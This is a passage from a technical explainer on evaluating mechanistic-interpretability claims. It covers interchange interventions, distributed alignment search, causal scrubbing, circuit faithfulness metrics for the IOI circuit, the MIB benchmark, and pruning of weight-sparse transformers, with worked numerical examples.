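Geiger and colleagues present this proxy as a constructive abstraction, but it seems to fail their condition. On the input (7, 3), the neurons have the values 4, 0 and 10, and the network outputs 7. On (3, 8), they have the values 0, 5 and 11. If we copy $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the second run into the first, the network outputs $(0 + 5 + 10)/2 = 7.5$. The proxy outputs 3, because changing its answer to "no" makes it pick $x_2$. On ordinary inputs, the proxy gets both the output and the intermediate step right. It fails after the copying because $y_1$ and $y_2$ store the size of the difference between the inputs as well as its sign, and the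 network uses both.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a *base* input and replace some of its activations with those from a run on a *source* input. We make the corresponding swap in the proxy and check whether the network's output matches the proxy's. Because the copied activations come from a real run, we know which value of the proxy's variable they should correspond to.

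Let's test Proxy 1 with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9). On the source, $s = 4 + 5 = 9$. If we put this value into the base run, the proxy outputs $9 + 3 = 12$.

Suppose we think that a group of activations, location $L$, holds $a + b$, when it really holds $b + c$. On the source, $L$ holds $5 + 9 = 14$. When we make the swap in the network, the network adds this 14 to the base value $a = 1$ and outputs 15, so Proxy 1 is wrong about $L$. The table shows what would happen if $L$ held something else and the rest of the network supplied whatever was missing from the sum.

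| What $L$ holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| $a + b$ | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 15 |
| $a + c$ | 15 |
| $a + b + c$ | 18 |

An output of 15 rules out $a + b$, but $L$ could still hold either $b + c$ or $a + c$. Another source, (4, 7, 9), can separate them, since the output would be 17 if $L$ holds $b + c$ and 15 if it holds $a + c$.

A wrong proxy can also pass a single swap by luck. To see how often, let the base be $(a, b, c)$ and the source $(a', b', c')$, with all six digits random and every digit equally likely. Proxy 1 predicts $a' + b' + c$, and a network with $b + c$ at $L$ returns $a + b' + c'$. These are equal exactly when

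$$a' - c' = a - c$$

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, $10 - |d|$ have the difference $d$, so each side equals $d$ with probability $(10 - |d|)/100$. The two sides are independent, so the probability that they are equal is

$$\sum_{d=-9}^{9} \left(\frac{10-|d|}{100}\right)^2 = \frac{10^2 + 2\,(9^2 + 8^2 + \dots + 1^2)}{10{,}000} = \frac{670}{10{,}000} = 0.067$$

The wrong proxy therefore agrees with the network in only 6.7% of swaps, even though its output is right for all 1,000 ordinary inputs.

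This percentage is the proxy's interchange-intervention accuracy. If $L$ held $a + b$, Proxy 1 would score 100%. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that real networks can perform a task perfectly and still score below 100% for a given proxy.

The score can be fairly high by chance when there are few possible outputs. Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, in which a network sees two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural proxy checks each pair and then compares the two answers. Suppose we look for the first answer in a location that has no effect on the output. Intervening there never changes the output, so the result agrees with the proxy whenever the proxy predicts no change. This happens when the first pairs of the base and source both match or both don't. With three equally likely shapes,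 a pair matches with probability 1/3, so the proxy predicts no change with probability $1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9$. The location therefore scores about 56%, so we should compare any score with that of an unrelated location.

For a network this small, we can check the exact condition. Its 81 inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source when we swap one of the proxy's two intermediate answers, and 531,441 when we swap both using separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand and confirmed with code that the proxy was exact on all these combinations.

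Researchers can't check every swap in a language model and shouldn't expect a perfect match, so in practice they use *approximate abstraction*. In Geiger and colleagues' version, researchers choose a way to compare two states, assign a probability to each intervention, and choose a statistic to summarise the results. This is the risk formula from *The Dead Salmons*, with interventions as the questions.

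An earlier version, from Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), uses the largest error over all interventions. When we test Proxy 1 on the network with $b + c$ at $L$, the average error is about 4.6 and the largest is 18. The largest error matters more to someone who needs a guarantee, but a random sample of swaps may miss it.

### Finding a variable that is spread over many neurons

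A low score may only mean that we looked in the wrong place, and Stanford AI Lab says the number of possible places is astronomically large. Its researchers narrowed the search with probes and attribution methods, the latter to identify activations with little influence on the output. But searching through sets of neurons won't work if the variable isn't represented by any particular set.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example. A network receives two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

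$$y_1 = 0.940\,x_1 + 0.342\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2$$

The next step undoes the rotation and outputs 1 if the two results add up to 2. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. If we replace only the base's $x_1$ with the source's, we should get (1, 1) and an output of 1. But neither neuron holds $x_1$ by itself, so if we copy $y_1$ from the source, the results add up to 1.77 and the network outputs 0.

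The variable $x_1$ lies along the direction (0.940, −0.342). On the base input, the neurons have the values (0.342, 0.940). Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 along this direction moves them to (1.282, 0.598), the values they have on the input (1, 1), and the network outputs 1.

*Distributed alignment search* learns such directions. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations of a layer on the base and the source. The method looks for $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix $Q_k$, and replaces the base activations with

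$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + Q_k Q_k^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

This copies the part of the source activations that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. To find the directions, researchers:

1. draw a base and a source at random;
2. make the swap in the proxy to get the predicted output;
3. run the network with $h_{\text{new}}$ in place of $h_b$;
4. measure how far its output is from the prediction, using cross-entropy loss;
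5. adjust the directions to reduce the loss, and repeat.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Geiger and colleagues report that the method worked on a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Nothing about the algorithm was visible in the network's weights, but after a learned rotation of one layer's activations, the natural proxy was a constructive abstraction of the network.

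The search uses the proxy's own predictions as its training signal, so researchers need to measure the final accuracy on swaps held out from training. The search also assumes that variables lie along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues cite simple recurrent networks whose "onion" representations break this assumption, and their theory also allows curved alignment maps. But the maps need some restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

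Researchers who can train the target themselves can train it to compute more like the proxy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced *interchange intervention training*, which fixes in advance where each variable should be in the network and adjusts the weights until swaps have the effects that the proxy predicts. The trained network follows a known algorithm more closely, but the method doesn't explain a network that already exists.

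### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether the output changes as the proxy predicts. We can also make only the swaps that should leave the output unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turns this idea into an algorithm that tests a whole hypothesis at once.

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the target's computation, a smaller graph that serves as the proxy, and a correspondence between their nodes. If a proxy node computes $s$, the hypothesis implies only that two inputs with the same value of $s$ are interchangeable at the corresponding target node. It doesn't have to specify which activation represents a value such as $s = 5$.

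Suppose that a network adds the contents of two locations, and our hypothesis is that $L_1$ holds $a + b$ and $L_2$ holds $c$. Causal scrubbing then works like this:

1. Pick a reference input at random, for example (2, 3, 4).
2. Start at the output and look at the nodes that feed into it. For each node that matters under the hypothesis, draw a random input that has the same value there as the reference input. For $L_1$ this could be (1, 4, 8), because $1 + 4 = 2 + 3$. For $L_2$ it could be (7, 1, 4), because $c$ is still 4.
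3. For nodes that don't matter under the hypothesis, take activations from any random input.
4. Work backwards in the same way. To compute $L_1$ on (1, 4, 8), for instance, take $a$ from any input with $a = 1$ and $b$ from any input with $b = 4$. Continue until there is nothing left to replace.
5. Compute the output from these mixed activations, and measure the loss against the right answer for the reference input. Average over many reference inputs.

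If the hypothesis is right, $L_1$ holds 5, $L_2$ holds 4, and the network still outputs 9. If $L_1$ instead holds $b + c$ and $L_2$ holds $a$, the output on the chosen inputs is $12 + 7 = 19$.

Redwood Research prefers this kind of resampling to ablation with zeros or averages because it replaces activations with ones the network normally produces. The replacements vary as much as usual, but they are related to the current input only through whatever the hypothesis preserves.

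The score is the *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{loss}_{\text{scrubbed}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{loss}_{\text{normal}}}$$

The shuffled loss is the network's loss after we randomly reassign the right answers among the inputs. If the normal loss is 0.5, the shuffled loss is 2.5 and the scrubbed loss is 1.0, the hypothesis recovers $1.5/2.0 = 75\%$ of the difference between the shuffled and normal losses.

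Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The basic hypothesis was that three attention heads pass on the important information. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened. The researchers then added claims about where these heads get their information. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss with claims about the first two heads, 84% with claims about the third, and 72% with both. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements (the full version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run), so they can fail in more ways.

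The method gave a worse result for the two-head circuit that continues repeated text, the one that completes "Ada" with "Brill". In a two-layer language model, the simple account of this circuit recovered only 35% of the loss. A revised account recovered 86%. It let the second head match three consecutive tokens rather than one, included more paths for information from the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads as detectors of repeated tokens. The simple account was broadly right, but it left out much of what made the model's predictions good.

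A high score doesn't prove that the hypothesis is right. At the extreme, we could claim that every node depends on the entire input. Then no two different inputs would be interchangeable, so the test would change nothing and we would recover 100% of the loss without having explained anything. So we should only compare scores between hypotheses that are about equally specific.

Redwood Research describes other ways in which a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can pass:

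- If two properties always occur together in the data, they make the same inputs interchangeable, so the test can't tell which one the network detects.
- A network may have a rule of thumb and a separate circuit that suppresses it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing circuit only does harm. A hypothesis that ignores this circuit removes the harm, which can make up for other things that the hypothesis leaves out.
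- If errors in two parts of the network tend to add up, resampling the parts independently makes the total error smaller. The scrubbed network may then do better than it should.

The researchers suggest letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to change its score as much as possible, which would expose mechanisms that the original hypothesis left out. Geiger and colleagues note another limitation. Causal scrubbing uses the proxy to determine which inputs are interchangeable, but never intervenes on the proxy to test what happens when a variable takes a different value.

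The test can also be too strict. It only allows swaps between inputs with exactly the same value, so it can't use near-matches when a variable is continuous. Sometimes no other input in the dataset has the right value.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later said that its main contribution was negative results, and that these led his team to abandon interpretability research. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models. He recommended judging techniques by their performance on practical tasks. A commenter replied that the published explanation of a small network for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test.

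### Checking the intermediate values directly

Both interchange-intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing judge a proxy by the network's final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets stricter requirements. It treats the network as a chain of components $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the proxy as a chain $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of the same length. At each step $i$, a map $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations into the proxy's values, and a second map $\gamma_i$ translates the proxy's values back into activations. Researchers in program analysis use a similar pair of maps, from which this idea comes, to relate a program to a simplified version of it.

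With these maps, we can compare the proxy's steps with the network's and run hybrids that are part network and part proxy. The paper sets out four axioms, each of which must hold at every step on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs.

| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After $i$ steps from the same input, the network's translated activations equal the proxy's values |
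| Component equivalence | Given the network's own state before step $i$, the proxy's step $i$ produces the right next value |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first $i$ steps with the proxy's leaves the output unchanged |
| Component replaceability | Replacing only step $i$ leaves the output unchanged |

If we write $t_{1..i}$ for the first $i$ steps of the network and $h_{1..i}$ for those of the proxy, prefix equivalence is

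$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(t_{1..i}(x)) = h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors accumulate. If each of 10 components is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chain could be wrong on as many as 10%. With 100 such components, the chain could be wrong on every input, so checking the components one at a time guarantees nothing about the chain.

The main case study is a two-layer transformer that Palumbo and colleagues trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_2$)", and the network has to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 possible assignments. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

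According to this interpretation, the first layer collects the two parts of each clause, and the second layer solves the problem by brute force. The second layer has 34 important neurons, which respond to formulas that particular assignments of the variables make true, and the network answers "yes" if any of these neurons is active.

The clauses that the researchers read from the first layer's activations were right on every test formula, if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" count as the same clause. Replacing the layer with the proxy's version changed the network's answer on about 4% of formulas.

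Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simpler one lists some choices for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent choices that make a neuron less active. The percentages below are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
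| Gets at least one neuron's state wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the network's answer when substituted | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple lists preserve the answer better than the trees but are much worse at predicting what the neurons do. If we looked only at outputs, we would choose the description that is less accurate about the mechanism. For both substitutions, the researchers counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but had to set active neurons to 2 when translating back. Without this adjustment, the substitutions changed up to 13.5% of answers for the lists and 24.9% for the trees. So the strength of a neuron's activation seems to matter, and both descriptions reduce it to on or off.

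Palumbo and colleagues see their axioms as complementary to causal abstraction. The general definition of causal abstraction compares complete states, including intermediate ones. But in an interchange-intervention analysis, Geiger and colleagues construct the alignment map by matching the activations on each input with the proxy's value on that input, so if the map exists, the values automatically agree on ordinary inputs. The map may not exist. For example, if $L$ holds $b + c$, it has the value 7 on both (2, 3, 4) and (1, 0, 7), and no map can turn 7 into both $a + b = 5$ and $a + b = 1$. The axioms require researchers to supply explicit maps and report how often the values disagree.

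However, when we check the axioms, we only substitute values that the proxy computes for the current input, so the output should never change. We still need interchange interventions to test whether a different value of $s$ would change the output by the right amount.

In the second case study, the result depended heavily on what counted as equal. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had explained a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. In their account, it represents the numbers as sines and cosines, combines these with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the highest total. These intermediate values are continuous, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two of them match. For the second step, they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on the rest of the proxy and the rest of the network. With this rule, the interpretation matched perfectly on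 the test data. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, $\epsilon$ for that step was 1, the worst possible result. The perfect match is therefore evidence that the second step has the right effect on later steps, but not that the network computes the particular sines and cosines in the explanation.

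## How is a circuit scored against the whole network?

A circuit consists of parts of the target, so we don't need an alignment map to compare the two. But the circuit's components take input from components outside it, so the score depends on how we ablate the rest of the target.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI). A simple algorithm can solve it by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

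Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that seems to do this. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to turn the *name movers*, heads near the output, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" instead. The circuit also contains *negative name movers*, which lower the score of the right name, and *backup name movers*, which take over if the regular ones stop working.

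The measure of performance is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full network $M$, and $F(C)$ that of the circuit $C$ with everything else ablated. $M \setminus K$ and $C \setminus K$ are the network and the circuit after we also ablate a set of components $K$. The three criteria are:

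- *Faithfulness*: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- *Completeness*: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- *Minimality*: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other circuit components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

To see why faithfulness isn't enough, suppose a network has two identical mechanisms and either one can do the task alone. A circuit that contains only the first is perfectly faithful. But if we ablate the first mechanism in both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network still does the task, so the circuit is incomplete. If the circuit contains both mechanisms, removing a component from one changes nothing because the other still works, so the component looks unnecessary. The minimality test therefore lets us ablate the other mechanism before removing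 the component.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The completeness gap was small when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads with the same function. But when they built subsets one component at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. In the minimality test, every component had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some had little more than that.

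They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, no larger than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone does not justify including those heads. Removing random subsets showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The full circuit therefore describes the network's redundancy better, though still incompletely.

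The circuit also led Wang and colleagues to predict that, if the network finds the answer by detecting duplicates, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. An extra sentence about Mary made the network rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an extra sentence about John. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

### How a circuit can recover more than 100%

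Researchers usually report faithfulness as a percentage of the network's performance:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\%$$

For the IOI circuit this is $3.10/3.56 = 87\%$. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, first subtract the performance of the *empty circuit* $\varnothing$, in which every component is ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

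If the logit difference is 4 for the network, 3 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, the first formula gives 75% and the second gives about 67%. The second formula gives zero for a circuit that does only as well as the empty circuit.

A score can exceed 100% because some components reduce the logit difference. Suppose the name movers add 6 to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 2, so the network's total is 4. A circuit without the negative name movers has a difference of 6 and recovers 150% by the first formula. It does the task better than the network, which makes it a less accurate proxy. A circuit that gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one has a negative score by the same formula.

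### The ablation is part of the task

Imagine a network whose logit difference is the product of two components' outputs, $A \times B$. Our circuit contains only $A$. On the prompt we are testing, $A = 4$ and $B = 1$, so the network's logit difference is 4. The average of $B$ over a set of reference prompts is 0.75, and on the particular prompt we use for resampling it is 0.5. The circuit's score depends on how we ablate $B$:

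| Ablation | Value of $B$ | Logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean | 0.75 | 3 | 75% |
| Resampled | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |

Zero ablation removes everything $B$ carries, including information that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that a name comes next. The other two methods keep whatever is constant across the reference prompts and remove only what varies.

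The score also depends on whether we ablate nodes or edges. A *node* is a component such as an attention head, and an *edge* is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference through a second head and subtracts 1 through a direct connection to the output. Our circuit includes both heads but not the direct connection. If we ablate only the nodes outside the circuit, the direct connection stays and we recover the network's full difference of 3. If we ablate the edges outside the circuit, we remove the direct connection and get a difference of 4, which is 133% of the network's.

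Finally, the score can depend on how we average over prompts. Suppose the network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. If we average the differences first, the circuit recovers $2/2.25 = 89\%$. If we first calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. And if we only count how often the circuit gives the right name the higher logit, it scores 100%.

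Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found effects like these in published circuits. Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by mean-ablating nodes and treating different token positions separately. Starting from this method, Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating edges rather than nodes raised the score substantially. With token positions kept separate, the median was well over 100%, although this version matches the original hypothesis best.
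- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating outside components at every token position, with no distinction between positions, lowered the score.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt before averaging raised it substantially.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the network's own logit difference is close to zero. An average near 100% may therefore combine prompts on which the circuit scores far above 100% with others on which it fails.

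The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary ... John") than when it came second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for automatically discovered IOI circuits with 5% of the edges. A circuit found on sentences where the repeated name came second scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences where it came first.

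Resampling also pushed a circuit below chance in a task where it was supposed to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Miller and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from an athlete in a different sport, and the circuit never named the correct sport. It did worse than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, because the new activations carried information about the wrong sport. The researchers who found this circuit were looking for where the recall happens and didn't claim to have found the whole circuit.

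Miller and colleagues also examined two networks whose mechanisms are known exactly, because a program called Tracr had compiled them from short pieces of code. In one, an edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the algorithms seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resampling requires and made all three algorithms work on edges, every one recovered it perfectly.

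The best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, but mean ablation is better if we take it for granted that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues add that we should test a hypothesis about edges by ablating edges.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests, three of them strict:

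- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the network are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- *Independence*: once we ablate the circuit, the performance of what remains tells us nothing about how well the full network does on the same input.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

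They tested six circuits, two of them from networks compiled with Tracr.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about 50% from the circuit for choosing a later year, with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result on minimality, because Wang and colleagues tested heads and could ablate other components first, whereas Shi and colleagues removed edges from an otherwise intact circuit.

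The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does better than the network, but not by how much. So a circuit that is always slightly worse fails, while one that is much better half the time and much worse the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't rule the property out. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

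The more flexible tests compare a circuit with random circuits. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. A random circuit of that size can still lack an edge that the task needs, so a much smaller circuit can be more faithful.

Results from ablating the circuit itself were harder to interpret. With resampled activations, ablating the IOI or later-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire network. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues concluded that this kind of damage isn't enough to judge a circuit.

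### What the benchmarks measure

MIB fixes the ablation method because scores are sensitive to it. It pairs each test prompt with a specified *counterfactual* prompt that supplies the replacement activations. This makes scores comparable, although they still depend on which counterfactuals the benchmark's designers chose. The circuit part covers four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four language models, and some of the test data is private.

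Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help a network do a task, and others wanted every component that affects it, including harmful ones. MIB has a separate score for each. A method produces circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the network's edges in the circuit:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

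The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) should be high, and the *circuit-model distance* (CMD) should be close to zero. If a method's circuits recover 150% at every size, its CPR is 1.5, which is higher than the 1 a perfect match would get, but its CMD is 0.5, the same as if they had recovered only 50%.

In the original comparison, the best method overall was a version of *edge attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge instead of ablating them one by one. Its CMD was 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 0.75 for random circuits, and 0.22 on the harder multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1. Measuring each edge's effect exactly wasn't always better. It gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, perhaps because the effect of removing several edges together isn't the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues also used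 fewer examples for this method because it was slow.

A shared task based on MIB added eight methods from three teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that combining several methods raised the CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from the gradient method's 1.85 to 2.43, while the CMD stayed at 0.03. Another submission, which kept only edges whose effects had a consistent sign, reduced the CMD to 0.02.

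A method's CPR and CMD can come from different sets of circuits. On IOI in Gemma 2, the gradient method had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04, but a set of circuits that recovers 320% on average must have a CMD of at least 2.2. These two scores must therefore come from different sets, so we shouldn't use them together to claim that one circuit is both strong and faithful.

In the newest comparison, the better method depended on the score. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested its own method against *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. *Matryoshka attribution* had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits recovered more than 100%. It did far worse on CMD, averaging about 0.92 against 0.24 for *Slaying the Hydra*. These results need independent confirmation because they use the public test data and come from the paper that proposed one of the two methods.

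*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) disputes that CMD is the better measure, arguing that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components with strong negative effects. If a small circuit includes these components, its performance drops and its CMD rises. The objection is reasonable if the goal is to rank components by importance. But a small circuit that performs much worse than the network is a poor proxy for it, even if all the circuit's components are important.

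Both scores test only where a circuit is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that hardly any benchmark tests whether researchers have correctly explained what a circuit's components do. MIB's second part comes closer to this. It uses interchange interventions to test whether particular activations hold a variable, such as the carried digit in addition. Distributed alignment search did best on this part overall, but for the carried digit its predictions were right in only 54% of swaps in Llama 3.1 and 31% in Gemma 2, averaged over layers.

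### A protocol with five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report five kinds of evidence for any mechanistic claim. For a circuit, these are:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the circuit account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating it has a meaningful effect |
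| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Is the circuit necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three scores below |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in their predictions of the network's outputs |

Completeness has a looser meaning here than in Wang and colleagues' work, because it doesn't require the circuit and the network to respond alike to further ablations. The scores for causal validity are

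$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{F(M \setminus C)}{F(M)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)},$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating } C \text{ on the target behaviour}}{\text{sum of its effects on the target and control behaviours}}$$

with all effects counted as positive. Sufficiency is the familiar percentage recovered. If ablating a circuit lowers performance by 3 on its own task and by 0.5 on each of two control tasks, its specificity is $3/4$.

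A network can use a component that has low necessity. The name movers would have a necessity of only 0.05, because the backup heads replace them when they are removed. Barez and colleagues say a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

The protocol has five steps. Researchers first define the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success. They then choose baselines, apply their method with several seeds and settings, measure all five dimensions, and report everything, including failures. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be arbitrary, that other measures may suit some cases better, and that the full evaluation is expensive, especially the studies with people.

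The protocol also doesn't specify the replacement activations, so two groups could follow it and get different scores for the same circuit. One remedy is to treat the ablation as another setting to vary. Barez and colleagues measure sensitivity to settings as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the average. For the invented circuit that recovered 0%, 75% and 50%, this comes to 1.8, a sign that readers shouldn't rely on any one of the three scores.

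### Very small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits easier to find by training transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero. They then *pruned* these models on narrow tasks, which means searching for a small set of nodes that still does the task when averages replace the activations of all the others. Each node is much smaller than an attention head and has a single number as its activation. The resulting circuits were small and looked readable.

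A 2026 replication mostly confirmed that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary models with the same loss, though the advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks. It also found four reasons to doubt that these circuits show what the network does.

First, pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task. In the real task, the model completes "when Leo ran," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". The nonsense version requires "is" after male names and "when" after female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size carries some information. But 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the model was never trained to produce.

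Pruning could also remove an important step that the original model uses. In the original model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit for the real task, the same head attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because pruning kept only nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the head passes on only the name.

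Some nodes changed roles after pruning. One responded to male names in the original model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. If we label these nodes by their behaviour in the circuit, we get a readable description of the pruned model that is wrong about the original.

The last piece of evidence came from a simplified IOI task, in which the right pronoun refers to the first of two people in the sentence. Every pruning prompt contained one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first person's gender or by picking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it couldn't have been relying on the second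 rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached a low enough loss to count, and many of those found only the second rule. Checking stability across seeds, as Barez and colleagues recommend, would have revealed that the circuits disagreed.

Part of the problem may be *layer normalisation*, which rescales activations inside the network. Pruning removes many small contributions to the right answer, and the final rescaling then amplifies the few that remain. When the replication fixed the scale at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller, so fixing the scale isn't a full solution.

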